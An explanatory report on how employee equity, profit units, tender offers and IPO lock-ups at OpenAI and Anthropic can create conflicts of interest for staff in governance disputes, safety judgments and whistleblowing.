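# Employee equity and profit shares as a source of conflicts of interest at AI labs

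## What AI lab staff own and when it becomes a conflict of interest

The companies that build the most capable AI systems pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or other claims on the company's future value. For many employees, the equity is worth far more than the salary. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are unusual in that each has a body with power over the board of directors, and part of that body's job is to put a public mission ahead of profit when the two diverge. A decision by that body, or a contest over who runs the company, can change the wealth of thousands of employees. Whether this gives them a conflict of interest depends on what they own and what duties they have to others.

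### Forms of staff equity

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. If the share price rises above that level, the holder can gain the difference. If it never does, the option is worthless. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the employee meets certain conditions, usually staying for a given time. Both normally vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. OpenAI long used profit participation units (PPUs) instead. Each was a claim on future profit with a cap on its growth. OpenAI's staff have held ordinary stock since the recapitalisation of October 2025, when the company's owners exchanged their old claims for new ones.

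Young companies like paying in equity because it costs no cash up front and gives employees a reason to stay until it vests. At AI companies, the bigger reason is probably competition for researchers. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which Quartz attributed to fierce competition for AI talent. With roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to about $6 billion for the year. Stock pay equaled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The same article puts OpenAI's average award at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public.

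### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguishes a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research, from secondary interests such as money. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on that work, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. The secondary interest is usually acceptable in itself, as when a doctor earns a living or an AI researcher owns shares. Ambition and loyalty to friends are also secondary interests, but policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate.

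On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone. Suppose a researcher at an AI company holds $10 million of its shares and has to judge whether a new model is safe to release. She has a conflict because a finding that delays the release may cost her money, and anyone who knows her holdings and her job can see that. It is harder to show that the shares changed her judgment, say by making her stop testing a day earlier than she otherwise would have. Someone would have to know what she would have concluded without the shares, and usually nobody does. She may not know herself, since the National Academies cite research in which people are influenced this way without being aware of it. Wrongdoing would further require her to breach a duty, for instance by leaving a bad result out of her report.

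The National Academies describe a finding of conflict of interest as "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". People with a conflict often ask to be judged by their motives or their decisions instead. The National Academies respond that outsiders can rarely work out motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. Many of the people who depend on a decision can't assess it either, and those who can may only manage it after the damage has occurred. A clean record therefore doesn't remove an AI company employee's conflict. Nor is a large shareholding evidence of a bad motive, because someone who takes the side that makes them richer may also have good reasons for taking it.

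OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A director who struggles with that balance has what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, rather than a conflict of interest, because both claims are legitimate. The director also has a conflict of interest when one decision would make the director's own shares more valuable.

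### Why AI labs are an unusual case

In an ordinary company, staff equity can reduce conflicts of interest. Employees and managers might prefer an easy life or a bigger department to higher profits, and shares give them a reason to want what the owners want. In explaining its own structure, Anthropic noted that companies often pay directors in stock for this reason, and that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Google's AI researchers are in roughly this position, because they hold shares in Alphabet and no body with a separate mission has authority over Alphabet's shareholders.

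The same shares can create a conflict of interest at a company whose controlling body can put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic justifies this kind of structure by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a business creates for people who have no contract with it. It thinks that AI could create very large ones, from economic disruption to threats to humanity, and that normal company law gives directors little reason to take them into account. If the controlling body delays a model or turns down an investor for the public's sake, it acts against the financial interest that equity pay was meant to give the staff.

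How often this would happen is debatable. Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed the company's structure, reports that the founders believe safety and profit go together. Equity could make staff more careful, because shareholders have good reason to fear an accident that would ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the public could lose far more. Anthropic also expects its special structure to matter mainly in extreme events, which are the cases where the two interests are most likely to diverge and where staff have the most money at stake.

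### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that by late 2023 the nonprofit's six-seat board held full governance rights over a company that employees and investors owned, and that no director could have a financial interest in it. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, and a Foundation committee oversees safety and security. But at the October 2025 closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also to sit on the Group's board, so the people already running the company would largely have decided whether to overrule it. OpenAI said that one of the seven would leave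 the Group's board within a year. The Foundation also owns a large part of the business, with interests worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those interests belong to the charity and not to its directors, but the charity now gains when the share price of the company it controls rises.

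Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a small group of trustees who own no Anthropic equity. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a late draft of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, describes how the trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Through a jointly held company, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which covers the election of the remaining directors. Other employees have a separate class of stock with votes on a few matters. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described when Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the first version of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If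 so, people with a great deal of equity have a check on the one body that Anthropic designed to be free of equity interests.

### How much staff hold

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company has had to file them. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its roughly 5,300 employees then held an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). The filing allows a rough check of that estimate. Employees had about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion. Four days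 after the listing, the share price was around $88, which would put the total near $250 billion.

The 2.9 billion options and awards come to about 17% of Anthropic's shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that the company had about 16.9 billion shares in June 2026, counting those it would have to issue under existing promises. The percentage is approximate because it probably leaves out shares that employees already own outright, and probably includes unvested awards that some people will forfeit by leaving.

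Holdings also vary widely around the average. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports estimates from the investment firm Hill that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have more than $100 million. Cameron cites an estimate from the same firm that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million. If that is right, the typical employee has roughly $10 million, far below the $44 million average. These estimates come from models, and nobody outside the company can check them against individual holdings.

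Staff ownership is harder to determine at OpenAI. The company is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* notes. A funding round reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). When the recapitalisation closed a year earlier, the Foundation had 26%, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors shared the remaining 47%. OpenAI did not break down the 47%, so it is only an upper limit on what staff own. A more detailed ownership table spread online in April 2026, but Parameter reported that somebody had apparently compiled it from public information, so it is weak evidence for anything OpenAI has not published.

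### Founders, managers and other staff

Anthropic's co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, worth some $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give most of it away. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic and control a much larger share of the vote through their joint company. Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the beginning and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the joint company, and his stake is not public.

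OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is in nearly the opposite position. He has no equity and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune (2026). *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". A drop would reduce the value of his employees' shares, but he has none. Having no equity removes the secondary interest that is easiest to measure, though a chief executive still has others, such as power and reputation.

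The holdings of safety staff would be the most useful to know, but very little information about them is available. The exception is Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Olah's 243 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A co-founder's stake is no guide to what a safety researcher who joined last year holds. Such a researcher probably holds far less than an early engineer, but could still have most of their wealth in one company.

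Other employees have little formal say over how the company runs, apart from the limited votes at Anthropic. Any power they have comes from their numbers and from how hard they are to replace. Former employees lose that power, but many keep their shares, so their wealth still depends on decisions they can influence only from outside.

### What each of them owes

Directors carry the heaviest legal duties. They must take care over their decisions and put the company's interests before their own. In a PBC, they must also balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. A director who stands to gain personally from a particular deal normally has to disclose the interest and often withdraw from the decision. Under Delaware's PBC statute, however, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when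 the board does that balancing. A director can therefore meet the legal test and still have a conflict in Thompson's sense.

Under Delaware law, senior officers such as a chief executive or finance chief owe much the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and that its trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation are likewise responsible for a charitable purpose, and state attorneys general oversee them.

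Ordinary employees generally owe much less. They must work loyally, follow lawful instructions and keep the company's secrets, and they owe these duties to the employer, not the public. After they leave, they mostly owe confidentiality and whatever else they agreed to in writing. Employees who own voting shares may usually vote them for their own benefit, as other small shareholders may. So an engineer who backs one side in a governance dispute to protect her shares probably hasn't broken any legal duty. She may not have a conflict of interest in the strict sense either, unless she has taken on some obligation to the mission that her vote or signature should reflect.

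Most safety researchers are legally ordinary employees, but their job is to make judgments that the board and the trustees depend on and can't easily check. On Thompson's account, such a professional role is enough to create a primary interest, so someone who tests models before release can have a serious conflict of interest without owing any of a director's duties.

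## How a stake becomes cash

An Anthropic employee with an average stake of $44 million could not sell most of it on the day the company listed. Part of it had probably not vested, a lock-up covered most of the rest, and she would owe tax on much of what she sold. An award becomes cash in several steps, and someone other than the employee sets the date of most of them. A governance dispute threatens her most when it falls just before one of those dates.

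### Award and vesting

Options, stock units and the PPUs that OpenAI formerly granted vest on a schedule. A common one at American technology companies runs for four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting on the first anniversary and the rest monthly or quarterly. Under that schedule, someone who leaves after ten months gets nothing and someone who leaves after two years keeps half.

A fast-rising share price makes leaving expensive almost by itself. Suppose an engineer receives stock units worth $4 million, and half of them vest over two years. If the share price rises fivefold in that time, the unvested half is worth $10 million, and she gives that up by resigning.

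Companies often make a retention grant, a new award with its own vesting schedule, when the price falls or when the first award has nearly finished vesting. They also use these grants to keep people whom a rival is trying to hire. A researcher who has stayed five years may have three or four schedules running at once, and she may never be able to leave without giving up an unvested award.

Until her units vest, an employee's main risk is losing or quitting her job shortly before a large instalment. A dispute can lead to this if it ends in dismissals or in an outcome she would want to resign over. After the units vest, her risk depends more on their price and on when she can next sell.

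### Tax before cash

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) notes that staff at a company that stays private for years may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it. In the United States, an RSU generally counts as income when the company delivers the share, at that day's value. Many private companies therefore add a second condition to the grant, such as a stock-market listing, so that staff receive the shares and owe the tax only once there is a market for them.

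Option holders choose when to exercise, which means paying the set price and taking the shares. With ordinary options, the gap between the shares' value and the option price counts as income at that point, even if the holder can't yet sell. An employee who exercised 10,000 Anthropic options at the average option price of $2.91, when shares were worth $83, would pay $29,100 and have $800,900 of taxable income. At a combined tax rate of 50%, chosen for simplicity, she would owe about $400,000. If a lock-up covered the shares and the price halved before it ended, she would receive $415,000 for shares that had cost her about $430,000, including tax.

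She can avoid this by waiting to exercise until she can sell on the same day. But someone who has already exercised may need a sale to pay the tax bill, and if the company postpones the sale past the tax deadline, she has to find the cash elsewhere.

### Who may buy

A private company can restrict the sale of its shares even after they vest. Before Anthropic's listing, its bylaws voided any share transfer that its board had not approved, so an unapproved buyer would not become a stockholder, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a notice published that February. The company also barred transfers to special purpose vehicles, which pool several investors' money to buy one holding. In May it named eight firms that were offering shares in breach of its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). OpenAI cracked down on unauthorised sales in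 the same period, according to the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

Companies have decent reasons for such rules. They want to know who their owners are, and the market in shares of famous private companies attracts fraud. But the rules mean that staff can lawfully sell only in the way the company offers. At Anthropic, the board that might be fighting over the company's direction also decided whether anyone could cash out, and staff could notice this without the board threatening anyone.

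### OpenAI's profit participation units

PPUs were harder to value than shares because they depended on future profit and OpenAI had no profit to distribute, having lost $38.5 billion in 2025. In practice, a PPU was worth what a buyer would pay for it in a sale that OpenAI arranged.

Accounts of OpenAI's job offers from the PPU years commonly give two further terms. A holder could not sell a unit for two years, and its value could not grow beyond ten times the value at grant. Both figures rest on these second-hand accounts and not on the text of a PPU agreement, so they are less certain than the existence of a ceiling. If the tenfold figure is right, a simplified formula for the value of a grant is:

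value = the smaller of 10G and G × V/V0

Here G is the grant's initial value, V0 is OpenAI's valuation at the time of the grant, and V is its current valuation. One example is a $2 million grant made when OpenAI was valued at $27 billion. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* reports that valuation for the company's 2023 staff sale.

| OpenAI's valuation | Value without a ceiling | Value with a tenfold ceiling |
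|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| $86 billion | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
| $270 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | $37 million | $20 million |
| $852 billion | $63 million | $20 million |

The last row is only a comparison, since the recapitalisation had removed the ceilings by the time OpenAI reached $852 billion.

The formula also ignores dilution, the shrinking of each existing unit's share of the company when new investors come in. In March 2026 investors put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion, or $852 billion including the new money. The new money did not make existing shares worth more. Using $730 billion in the formula gives an uncapped value of $54 million, and allowing for earlier rounds would lower it further.

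A ceiling changes what the holder stands to lose. Below a valuation of $270 billion, each extra billion adds about $74,000 to this grant. Above that level, changes in the valuation don't affect the grant's value. A colleague who received $2 million of units at an $86 billion valuation would, by the same formula, have $19.8 million at $852 billion, almost the same as the earlier hire. But she would lose money in any fall from there, while the earlier hire would lose nothing even if the valuation fell by two-thirds. The two could therefore have quite different interests in a decision to slow down, even though their stakes are nearly identical on paper.

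The two-year restriction matters at least as much. If the reported rule ran from the date of the grant, an employee who received units in early 2023 could not have sold them until early 2025. She would have missed the 2024 sale and the one OpenAI was arranging, at a valuation of about $86 billion, when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The $6.4 million in the table was therefore a paper figure for her, and the first large sale she could have joined came in October 2025.

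### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the company finds a buyer for its employees' shares. OpenAI's buyers have included the investment firms Thrive Capital and SoftBank. A company can also buy the shares itself, usually with money it has raised from investors or earned from customers.

The price normally follows the latest funding round, since the round is the best available evidence of the company's value. Wilson reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was planning a sale based on its $730 billion valuation, and 金融界 later gave a valuation of $852 billion for the completed sale. The two reports are consistent, because the higher figure includes $122 billion of new money.

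Next, the company decides who may take part. It can require a minimum length of service, exclude unvested units, or treat former staff less favourably than current staff, as OpenAI has done at times. It usually also limits how much each person can sell, in dollars or as a percentage of their vested holding. If staff offer $10 billion of shares and the buyers want only $6 billion, a common solution is to accept 60% of what each person offered.

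Employees then receive the terms and choose whether to sell. US rules generally require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, but the preparation takes much longer. The process for OpenAI's 2023 sale began the previous autumn, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft. The process for the August 2026 sale ran from March, when OpenAI closed its funding round, until the summer.

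Sellers are paid only at closing, once the conditions in the offer have been met. Private companies seldom publish these conditions, which vary, but they typically require that no court or regulator blocks the sale, that a linked funding round goes through, and that nothing has seriously damaged the business in the meantime. A buyer may also require a minimum number of shares. If a condition fails, the buyer can usually withdraw. In April 2020, SoftBank dropped an offer of about $3 billion for shares in the office-rental company WeWork, saying that several closing conditions had not been met. The company whose shares are being sold can also cancel an offer before it opens.

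Staff are most exposed between the announcement of a price and the payment. During that period, an employee knows roughly what she will receive and may have made plans for the money, but doesn't have it yet. A boardroom crisis in those weeks could lower the price or give the buyer a reason to withdraw. After the payment, a crisis could reduce the value only of the shares she kept.

### The main staff sales

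The 2023 terms below come from Victor and Woo, and the details of OpenAI's later completed sales come from 金融界. The details of Anthropic's 2025 buyback come from Wilson, and its 2026 valuation comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). A dash means these reports give no figure.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Amount | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
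| OpenAI | 2023 | about $27 billion | — | outside investors |
| OpenAI | arranged in late 2023 | about $86 billion | — | outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2024 | — | $1.5 billion | outside investors |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | outside investors |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | $58 billion | — | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | early 2026 | at least $350 billion | below the $5–6 billion investors wanted | outside investors |

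Wilson, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI had completed at least eight sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought its staff more than $9 billion. The August sale raised the total above $16 billion. Roughly four-fifths of that came from two sales about ten months apart, in October 2025 and August 2026. For comparison, Carta, which keeps ownership records for private companies, counted about $1.7 billion of staff share sales in all of 2025. OpenAI's October sale alone was almost four times that, so Carta's count presumably leaves OpenAI out.

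OpenAI was the buyer in August 2026, so staff depended on the company having $7 billion to spare and choosing to spend it on their shares, rather than on an outside investor completing the purchase. The purchase cost nearly twice the $3.7 billion of cash that OpenAI had used up in the first quarter of that year. The company could afford it because it had just raised $122 billion. In a worse year, a board might have to choose between paying for computing power and letting staff cash out, and every employee with vested shares would have a personal interest in that choice.

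Regular sales probably reduce employees' financial exposure overall, because people who have already cashed out several million dollars have less at stake in the next sale. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data company Caplight, told The Information that companies face pressure to offer sales once long-serving staff have fully vested. Those staff may come to expect a sale every year and see a cancelled one as a pay cut.

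### Anthropic's 2026 staff sale

In February 2026, Anthropic prepared an employee share sale alongside a funding round expected to raise more than $20 billion. The planned price valued the company at $350 billion or more before the new investment. Investors were reportedly ready to buy $5–6 billion of shares, but employees sold less than that.

A possible reason, reported by 金融界 citing The Information, is that some employees expected a better price after the listing. If so, they were right, as Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion in about nine months. Part of that increase was money from new investors, so the share price rose by less than the valuation did, but it still rose several-fold.

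The small sale does not prove that staff cared more about the mission than money, or the reverse. Both a committed employee and someone hoping for a higher price would keep their shares, and limits on individual sales could also have held the total down. By keeping their shares, employees went into the listing with more wealth at stake than if they had sold, and their next chance to turn it into cash moved from February to November.

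### Anthropic's listing

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and existing owners sometimes sell theirs too. In August 2026, Anthropic was working on a plan to let its shareholders do this and was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

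The offering price was not final until shortly before trading began. Anthropic's filing of 17 November still gave an expected range of $70 to $78. The final price was $83, after investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. The first trade was at $111.50.

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares at the offer price of $83, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Their combined 23,648,646 shares match the number that Anthropic (2026) said existing holders had sold in the offering, so the founders were the only existing owners who sold at that stage. Their proceeds depended on the price the banks set on the day of pricing. Each founder made about $30 million more at $83 than they would have at the middle of the expected range.

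Other staff had to wait for trading to begin. This was not necessarily a worse deal, because an employee who sold at the very start could have received $111.50 a share, a third more than the founders did. But unlike the founders, employees didn't know their price in advance, and by 24 November the stock had closed at $81.91, below the offer price.

### The lock-up

A lock-up is normally a contract with the banks that run the listing, which ask for it because heavy selling by insiders in the first days could sharply lower the share price. Many companies lift the restriction on a single date, often 180 days after the listing, but Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives most of the schedule from the final prospectus, and Novaknown adds details of the shares for staff and founders.

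| When | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers who are not founders | 10% of their locked shares, up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Larger holders | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Larger holders | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Larger holders | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Larger holders | 353 million |
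| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | Staff and others | another 35% for staff; about 1.7 billion in all |
| About 180 days after the listing | Founders | 29% of their shares |
| In steps after later results | Remaining holders | the rest |

The first-day limit applied to the group's total holdings and came with other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At $83, the 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but nobody outside the company knows how many came from staff, because ordinary employees don't have to report their sales.

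An employee might have 120,000 vested shares, worth almost $10 million at the offer price. If the 10% limit applies to her individually, she can sell 12,000 on the first day, which brings in $1.34 million before tax at the opening price. By the close on 24 November, her other 108,000 shares are worth $3.2 million less than at the opening price, and she can't sell any of them. She can sell another 42,000 after the annual results and the last 66,000 in later steps.

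If 315 million shares are 10% of what this group holds, the next 35% is about 1.1 billion shares, worth about $90 billion at the price on 24 November. The publication of the 2026 results, due in early 2027, therefore matters much more to staff than the listing did. Larger holders can start selling in December, so they could push the price down before most employees get another chance to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that employees who held on to their shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, lost out when the price fell sharply in the six months after the company listed.

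Even after a lock-up ends, staff can't sell whenever they like. US law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and listed companies usually let staff trade only for a few weeks after each set of results. AI researchers often know about unreleased models, and sometimes about unreported safety problems. A lock-up that ends just after results fits this schedule, because investors then have recent information. Employees at these companies can therefore sell only in short windows, and bad news could reach the market during the several weeks between them, before employees can sell.

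Listing therefore splits one large risk into several smaller ones. Before November 2026, an Anthropic employee with vested shares depended on the company to arrange a sale or go public if she wanted to sell. She now has a daily market price and a rough timetable for selling, and she can reduce her stake each time more of her shares are released from the lock-up. Her unvested pay still follows its own schedule and may keep her financially exposed to the company long after the lock-up ends.

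### OpenAI's unfinished listing

OpenAI's staff are still waiting for the company to go public. It filed draft listing papers in June 2026. According to 金融界, its advisers then gave Altman a choice between listing by the end of the year at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027. Altman reportedly rejected any valuation below $1 trillion. Since he has no equity, the delay cost him no money. Employees who needed cash for a house or a tax bill might have preferred the earlier date, while those who could afford to wait might have agreed with him.

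In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

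The August sale gave some of OpenAI's staff cash to live on during the delay. Their remaining shares have no public price and no published lock-up terms. If OpenAI keeps to its plan and imposes a lock-up like Anthropic's, many of them will have most of their wealth in OpenAI shares through the first half of 2027 and for some months after.

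## How a pending payout can change a choice in a dispute

An employee who expects to sell her shares next month has a financial reason to care who wins a governance dispute this month. Whether she acts on it depends partly on how much she can affect the outcome. A director with the deciding vote can settle the dispute alone, but an employee whose signature is one of hundreds usually has very little effect.

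### The money at stake in one act

The money at stake for one person in one act equals the change that the act makes to the probability of an outcome, times the difference in her wealth between the outcomes:

money at stake = Δp × ΔW

Here Δp is the change in probability and ΔW is the difference in wealth.

A hypothetical employee has $8 million of shares to sell in a tender offer. The board has just dismissed the chief executive, and the employee expects to lose 60% of that value, or $4.8 million, if the sale fails. Her colleagues are collecting signatures for a letter asking the board to back down. The table assumes that 500 people might sign and that every signature counts equally.

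| Act | Change in the odds that the sale goes ahead | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | 0.1 percentage points | $4,800 |
| All 500 sign | 50 points | $2.4 million |
| The other 499 sign and she doesn't | 49.9 points | $2,395,200 |

She gets almost all of the letter's benefit even if only others sign. If signing carries a 1% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her $1 million of unvested shares, the expected cost is $10,000, about twice what she gains by signing. Money is therefore a much better explanation for a shared wish that the board back down than for any one person's decision to sign.

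In practice, a famous researcher's signature changes the odds more than a new recruit's, and some employees can change an outcome without any letter. Suppose a safety researcher with the same $8 million in shares is testing a model before release. Her report could raise the chance of a delay by 20 percentage points, and a delay would cut the value of her shares by 10%. What she writes could therefore change the expected value of her shares by $160,000, over 30 times as much as signing the letter would. A letter signed by hundreds of people attracts far more attention than a test report, but the report's author can face much greater financial pressure than each signer.

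### Coordination, peer pressure and outside offers

Signing a letter becomes less risky as more employees sign, because a board can dismiss five people much more easily than 500. An employee who is unwilling to sign first may be happy to sign once hundreds of others have. The first few dozen signatures are the hardest to get, because everyone would rather see others go first. A pending sale makes them easier to get because everyone knows the price and the date, so each employee can guess that most of her colleagues want the sale to go ahead, even if nobody mentions money.

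Colleagues also have a reason to press her to sign. Her signature is worth $4,800 to her and almost $2.4 million to the other 499 people combined. If she doesn't sign, they may notice, and she has to go on working with them. She might well sign for that reason alone. The payout would then have influenced her through other people's interests, and her signature would be weak evidence of what she wanted herself.

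An outside job offer reduces what an employee could lose in a dispute, but it also makes a threat to resign believable. If a rival offers to replace $3 million of the $4.8 million she would lose, she has only $1.8 million at stake. Without the offer, a joint threat might move the odds by only 10 points, which is worth $480,000 to her. With it, the threat might move them by 50 points, which is worth $900,000 even though she has less to lose. An employer that offers jobs to a whole workforce, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, can therefore reduce what staff could lose and give them more power in the dispute.

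### Self-serving judgment

A pending payout is more likely to affect a choice by changing what people believe than through explicit calculation, since few people in a crisis multiply probabilities by dollars. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this kind of influence on 98 business students. They paired the students and randomly assigned one in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each then guessed what a judge with the same papers had awarded, and could earn money or course credit for a close guess.

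In the 26 pairs that received no further help, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a gap of about 71% of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, with each side losing $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes it took, and 35% of them failed. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by less than $5,000, and only 4% failed to settle.

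The students got their roles at random, so the roles must have caused the difference in their guesses. They also had a reason to guess accurately, which suggests that many of them believed what they wrote. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, traces the bias to selective evaluation of information and describes a field study that found a similar bias about fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Simply telling people about the bias did not help; they expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune.

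An employee whose payout is put at risk by a board decision may judge that decision with a bias. She may find criticism of the board's secrecy and poor planning convincing and give less thought to why the directors acted. She can then honestly say that she opposes them for the sake of the mission. Directors are open to the same bias because they have reputations to protect after a controversial decision.

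The size of the effect in the experiment probably doesn't carry over to AI companies. The students had grades at stake, and their question had a known answer. Nobody can check whether dismissing a chief executive served humanity, which leaves more room for self-serving judgment and makes it harder to detect.

### Who joins and who stays

Equity can also change the balance of opinion at a company by affecting who works there, even if nobody changes their mind. A job candidate who expects the company to grow quickly will value its shares more than one who expects regulators to slow it down, so an offer made mostly in shares appeals more to the first candidate. People who think the company is moving too fast may also leave sooner.

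Even modest differences add up. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees have serious doubts about its direction, and each year 30% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of the others. After three years with no hiring, about 7 doubters and 58 others remain, and the doubters' share has fallen from 20% to 11%. If the remaining staff then side with management almost unanimously in a dispute, part of that unanimity comes from the earlier departures.

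Vesting partly counteracts this by giving doubters a reason to stay until their next instalment, though they may keep quiet while they wait. AI companies also recruit many people who want to work on safety, which counteracts it further. The net effect at OpenAI or Anthropic could go either way, and it may differ between a safety team and a sales department.

### Silence when all the staff gain

A letter needs many signers, but one employee can make a hidden problem public by herself. If the disclosure would lower the share price by 10%, an employee with $8 million of shares would lose $800,000 by making it, and her colleagues' shares would fall by the same percentage. She would lose no money by staying silent, and she wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone.

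The best evidence on whether equity keeps staff quiet comes from accounting misconduct. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 784 cases at 663 American companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and compared them with other large companies that had no such allegation (AthensCEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School*, 2016). During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies gave ordinary employees options equal to an average of 2.49% of the company's shares, against 1.62% at the comparison companies. Fortune (2017) gives a smaller relative difference of 14%, probably because that figure adjusts for other differences between the companies.

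Accused companies with an employee whistleblower had granted options worth 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those without one. The researchers concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asks for more research to rule out other explanations. A fast-growing company, for example, might grant many options and also exaggerate its results without intending to buy silence. The sample also leaves out frauds that never came to light, where silence was most complete.

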